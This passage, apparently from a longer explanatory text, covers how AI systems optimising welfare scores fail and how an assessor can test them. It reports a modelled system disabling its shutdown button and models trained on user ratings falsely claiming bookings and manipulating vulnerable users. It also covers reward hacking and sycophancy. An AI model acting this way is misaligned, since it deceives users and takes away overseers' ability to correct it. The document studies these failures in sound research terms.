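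Another problem is that the system might stop people from turning it off. In the model, a person has more power while the system is running, and working pause and destroy buttons add to that power. For most settings, the system disables the destroy button because destruction would end its help permanently. It usually leaves the pause button working. In one simulation, the person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. A working pause button adds one bit, while pausing the system removes ten. The system therefore keeps the button only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. It has more reason to disable the button when people rely on it more.

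Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it, so they aren't clearly undesirable. This reply is the weakest part of their case, because people want a pause button mainly for when the system's model or objective is wrong. In those cases, the system's own estimate of human power is no reason to trust the system.

Their proposed changes are more convincing. Penalizing the system for any gap between people's beliefs about each other and its own predictions would discourage the lie to Ana and Ben. The designer could also make the system assume a small chance, at every step, that it will break down or turn against people. It would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it, which would make a pause less harmful. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests with real people in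 large environments.

They also describe a more modest use of the score, as a limit on a system that pursues another objective. An assistant would work towards its user's goals but take only actions that it doesn't expect to reduce humanity's long-term power below the present level. This would give bystanders some protection without treating power as the whole of welfare. But the limit would allow many actions, and the assistant still couldn't choose among them without an estimate of what is good for people.

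## Optimising an estimate of welfare and checking the result

A designer who has settled the earlier questions has an estimate of how good each option would be for everyone affected. Even when these estimates are right on average, a system that picks the option with the highest estimate can overestimate how good that option is. Suppose a system compares 100 ways of running the hall that are in fact equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the option the system picks will look, on average, about 2.5 better than it is.

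Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example with three options, the option with the highest estimate is overrated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With 1,000 options the figure is about 3.2, so a system that searches more widely overrates what it finds by more.

An option can disappoint even when it was the best choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the disappointment, which is the gap between the winner's estimate and its own true value, from the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option. The difference between these gaps is the welfare lost by picking the wrong option. In the hall example both gaps are 2.5, so the choice lost no welfare. The disappointment also shrinks when the true values lie further apart, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulations confirms.

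The curse does cost welfare when some estimates are less reliable than others. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate by Bayes' theorem, which they call "disciplined skepticism". With normal errors, this moves the estimate towards the average of all options:

adjusted = average + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − average)

where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e that of the error. Suppose the true values average 0 and s is 1. A weekly class has an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5, which adjusts to 1.6. An untried festival has an estimate of 5 with an error of 2, which adjusts to 1.0. A system that used the raw estimates would hold the festival. This matters more for powerful systems, because the options only they can find are also the ones about which people have the least evidence.

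### When a higher score means less welfare

The adjustment assumes that the errors have no pattern and that the designer knows how large they are. A reward model's errors usually do have a pattern, and a system that maximises the model's score will find it. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model writes one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. Only the rare answer has this feature, with a value of 1, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The score ranks the two common answers correctly. Suppose the developer trains the model with RLHF's drift penalty, λ, and that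 training works perfectly. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| λ | Share of the rare answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The score rises all the way down the table. True quality rises at first and then falls well below where it started.

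Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same shape in real reward models in 2023. They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human annotators, trained a proxy on its judgements and optimised against the proxy. The gold score first rose with the square root of the drift from the starting model, and later fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift, measured as KL divergence, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

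√min(log M, K)

The paper's explanation is close to the example of the 100 options. Picking the best of N answers produces a drift K of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 when N is 100. The theorem limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, about 2.7 here, and the best of 100 random draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. All of this gain is real if the reward model is perfect, but with an imperfect model the comparisons limit how much is real, and searching beyond that limit finds mostly errors.

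Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted the peak gold scores closely, even after random noise had reversed a third of the labels. If the gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. However, the test measured how well small models imitate a large one, and people's judgements have biases that the gold model may lack. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work the use of human preferences and the case of training a policy instead of picking among samples.

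Other evidence suggests that the pattern is common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it in RLHF, in methods that don't use a reward model, and in systems that pick among finished answers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that it is less severe with larger reward models. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model trained on surface features of its answers raised its proxy reward from −0.5 to 1.7, while its true reward stayed near zero.

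*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that optimising a wrong objective does more damage as the system becomes more capable. A humanoid robot with random controls falls over, but a superintelligent robot maximising a random reward function would rearrange the world in a way that would nearly always be terrible for people. The paper gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that maximises a fixed score for outcomes causes a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount makes the outcome valuable.

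The argument assumes that almost every possible outcome is far worse than the present one, and that the system knows how to reach any of them. These assumptions are plausible for a system able to remake the world, but much less so for one that allocates a hall. The argument also assumes a fixed objective, so it doesn't cover cases where designers notice a problem and can still correct it.

### Changing the people who give the score

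Even when a score is accurate, a system can also raise it by changing the people who give it, which is why Hibbard gave up his early proposal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem using a model in which a person's reward function can change and the system's actions affect how it changes.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He currently rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates every further exposure at +100. A system that adds up the ratings he gives at each of three steps gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time compute a sum of this kind.

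Scoring everything by Bob's present preferences, as Hibbard later proposed, would protect him here. But if Bob already believed the theories, the same rule would keep him believing them and restore his belief if he began to doubt. The rule can also make people miserable by fulfilling an old ambition. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that used Derek's original preferences would make him a poet and keep him one.

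Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules:

| Whose preferences score each moment | How the rule fails |
|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | It rewards converting Bob |
| The person's at the end | It rewards any influence that leaves the person approving |
| The person's at the start | It locks in old views, or makes Derek a poet |
| Those the person would have had without the system | It forgoes improvements that only the system could bring, and can still make Derek a poet |
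| The person's at that moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often the system may do nothing |
| The person's at that moment, looking only one step ahead | It still rewards clickbait, whose cost in lost trust comes later |
| A set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to justify the choice, and the person may still end up with other preferences |
| Every set the person could come to have, all of which must favour the system's plan over inaction | Often the system may do nothing |

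They conclude that each rule either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be much use. A cleverer formula couldn't solve this, because a student who dreads mathematics and comes to love it could have the same ratings as Bob, so we can't tell education from indoctrination by ratings alone.

Some theories of welfare can be used to judge whether Bob is better off after his preferences change. A hedonist can ask whether his new life is more pleasant, and an objective list theorist can point out that he now knows less. Both use a standard that stays the same when Bob's preferences change. A desire theorist has no such standard and needs a separate account of which changes in desire are legitimate, which is a disadvantage of desire theories for anyone designing a persuasive system.

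### Training on users' approval

Developers can train a language model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training can produce. They took a small model that had already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from other language models that simulated users.

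Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. Users who wanted to take drugs gave it good ratings when it encouraged them, so it learned to do so.

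Most worryingly, when only 2% of the therapy users were responsive to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from their background and manipulated them, while treating nearly everyone else properly. Adding ordinary safety data to the training barely reduced the harm, but it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation.

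The experiment shows what behaviour this kind of training can find, but it gives much less evidence of how often real users would reward that behaviour. The researchers wrote the descriptions of the vulnerable users to make them gullible, and they admit that one of the four settings is unrealistic.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released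 the update anyway. Because the update combined several changes, the account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

Research from 2026 compares users' approval with other things that matter to them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring later welfare. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The sycophantic group found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt better after them. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral group's 5.70. In a separate study, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three chatbots chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

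The difference in satisfaction is small, the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and the groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. A hedonist would also have to count the good feelings after each conversation. Still, anyone measuring welfare by approval would have recorded only a gain.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a chatbot told to put accuracy first kept to the truth under pressure in 81.9% of cases, compared with 59.6% for the same model without that instruction. Users found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. They rated versions told to flatter no higher than the ordinary model, so they seem to have penalised disagreement more than they rewarded extra flattery. The quality of the emails people wrote with the chatbots' advice did not differ significantly between versions.

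*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got more thumbs-up than average. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers note that the ratings may partly reflect a genuine wish to defer to someone, and most of the conversations show only a potential for harm. But the regret is evidence that people's approval at the time can conflict with their later judgement.

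### Training on welfare without getting a system that pursues it

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained on a perfect welfare score still might not pursue welfare, or even the score. In many common algorithms, reward makes the computations that produced the rewarded action more likely to run again. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up, but doesn't automatically make it want reward. A robot that later learns about a button that triggers its reward may have no interest in pressing it, since that puts no rubbish away.

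Suppose that in every training case for the hall, the best use for the people affected was also the quietest. A system that learned to choose the quietest use would earn the same reward as one that learned to choose the use best for people's welfare. The two would behave differently only when a louder use, such as a party, was better for the neighbours.

Turner argues that a system needn't care mainly about reward just because training selects for systems that get a lot of it. In his view, training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, and evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people who care mainly about that. Theorems which guarantee that a learner will maximise reward don't rebut this, because they assume that it explores every option. People don't, for example, and someone who never tries drugs won't become addicted to them, however rewarding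 they would be.

Williams and colleagues take the more usual view that systems trained to maximise a signal have an incentive to influence its source by any means. A sceptical commenter on Turner's essay also points out that developers typically use training to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. Turner concedes that some algorithms might produce systems that care about reward, that training on many unrelated tasks could favour such systems, and that starting from a pretrained language model may affect the outcome.

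The experiment on user approval fits both views. The model learned to lie about bookings because lying had earned good ratings, and it could have learned this without any concept of a rating. So training on a flawed score is dangerous even if Turner is right, because it strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score. However, his argument undermines the inference that training on an accurate score will give a model a good goal.

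A designer can partly avoid the gap by building a system that explicitly predicts outcomes, computes their welfare and picks the best, as in the formulas from Hibbard and Dewey. This reduces uncertainty about the system's goal, because the system does pursue its score. But its choices also follow every error in the score, so it is fully exposed to Goodhart's law.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for the system to remain uncertain about welfare. It can adjust unreliable estimates towards the average, weigh several utility functions as Dewey proposed, and ask people when the answer would change its choice. This works only if the system's uncertainty reflects where its estimates could be wrong. If all the utility functions it considers overrate smiling faces, it will be confident in a wrong estimate of welfare.

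Soft maximisation favours options with high scores without always taking the highest. With λ at 0.1 in the example of the three answers, it produced the best result in the table. A related method, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor calls a *quantilizer*, picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of what the starting model would have written. This makes no answer more than ten times as likely as before, so the rare answer's share rises from 2% to at most 20%, and the average quality is 0.80. However, the system may miss the best option even when the score is right. The method also gives little protection if the rare answer is catastrophic, since ten times a small chance may be far too high.

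A limit on drift has a similar effect. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because slower growth wastes information and faster growth leads the system to exploit errors. But a system held close to its starting model keeps that model's faults. Gölz and colleagues showed that a penalty on drift can make RLHF favour a much worse answer when the starting model almost never gives the best one.

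If the designer judges outcomes by views that the system hasn't influenced, the system doesn't benefit directly from manipulating people. The designer could ask people for their views before they use the system, or ask similar people who never use it. However, old mistakes then affect the assessment for longer, and comparison groups become hard to find once nearly everyone uses such systems.

Side constraints can forbid particular ways of getting a high score, such as lying or altering a sensor. They are useful because a designer can often recognise a forbidden act more easily than measure its effect on welfare. But they leave the incentive in place, so a system under strong optimisation will tend to find other ways that the constraints don't cover. For example, Williams and colleagues saw subtler manipulation after filtering.

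When people can reverse a system's mistakes, adjusted estimates, a drift limit and a few firm constraints probably have small drawbacks compared with the failures they prevent. But none of these safeguards is a good reason to let a system make irreversible changes based on its own score.

### Six tests for an assessor

An assessor who didn't build the system can check it without knowing anyone's true utility function. For the tests below, the assessor needs access to the scoring method and a safe copy of the system.

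1. *Rescale one person's utilities.* Multiply all of Ana's numbers by 5 and run the system again. If its choice changes, as the choice for the hall does under a plain sum, the result depends on the unit chosen for Ana, and the designer should be able to defend that unit. If nothing ever changes, however large the factor, the system probably ignores how much each person has at stake.

2. *Duplicate an option.* Add several near-copies of one option, some slightly worse. If the original's rank against the other options changes, the score measures success against a particular list of alternatives, and whoever writes the list can influence the result.

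3. *Test a unanimous preference.* Find pairs of outcomes where everyone affected prefers the same one for good reasons, and check that the system does too. A reversal can't be a fair compromise between people, because nobody benefits from it. It shows that the reward model can't represent what people want or that training sacrificed these cases to fit others.

4. *Tamper with the signal.* Give the system a way to raise the score without improving anyone's life, such as editing a rating, hiding an error or flattering the rater. If it does so, it is following the signal away from welfare. If it doesn't, the evidence is weaker, because the model that manipulated 2% of users would pass a test on typical ones. The assessor should include vulnerable users, and cases where the user can't see what the system did.

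5. *Vary the welfare theory.* Score the system's main choices separately by pleasure, by informed desire and by a list of goods. If the theories agree, the designer needn't settle which is true. If they disagree, as they do about Ben and the feed, the choice rests on a philosophical assumption that the designer should state, and people may have to make the decision themselves.

6. *Compare with a welfare measure not used in training.* Suitable measures include people's satisfaction some weeks later, their regrets, their health, or the judgement of people who never used the system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise advises checking a trained model against human judgements held back from training.

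The last test is most informative when the developer supplies several versions of the system, from lightly to heavily optimised. Some shortfall between the score and the independent measure is normal, because choosing the option with the highest score favours overestimates (the optimiser's curse). If the independent measure levels off while the score rises, further optimisation is wasted. If the independent measure falls, the system is exploiting errors in the score or changing the people who give the score, and the developer should return to an earlier version. If the independent measure is low from the start, the score was probably never a good estimate of welfare, or the system learned some other goal.

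The assessor should also look at each group of users separately, since average welfare can rise even if some people would have been better off without the system. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) uses *uplift* to mean that every type of user does better with an algorithm's help than alone, and shows that in some cases the algorithm with the highest total welfare doesn't produce uplift.

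The independent measure stays independent only while nobody optimises for it. A developer who tries fifty versions and releases the one that scores best on the assessor's measure has optimised for it. The assessor therefore needs new participants for each assessment and, occasionally, a new measure.
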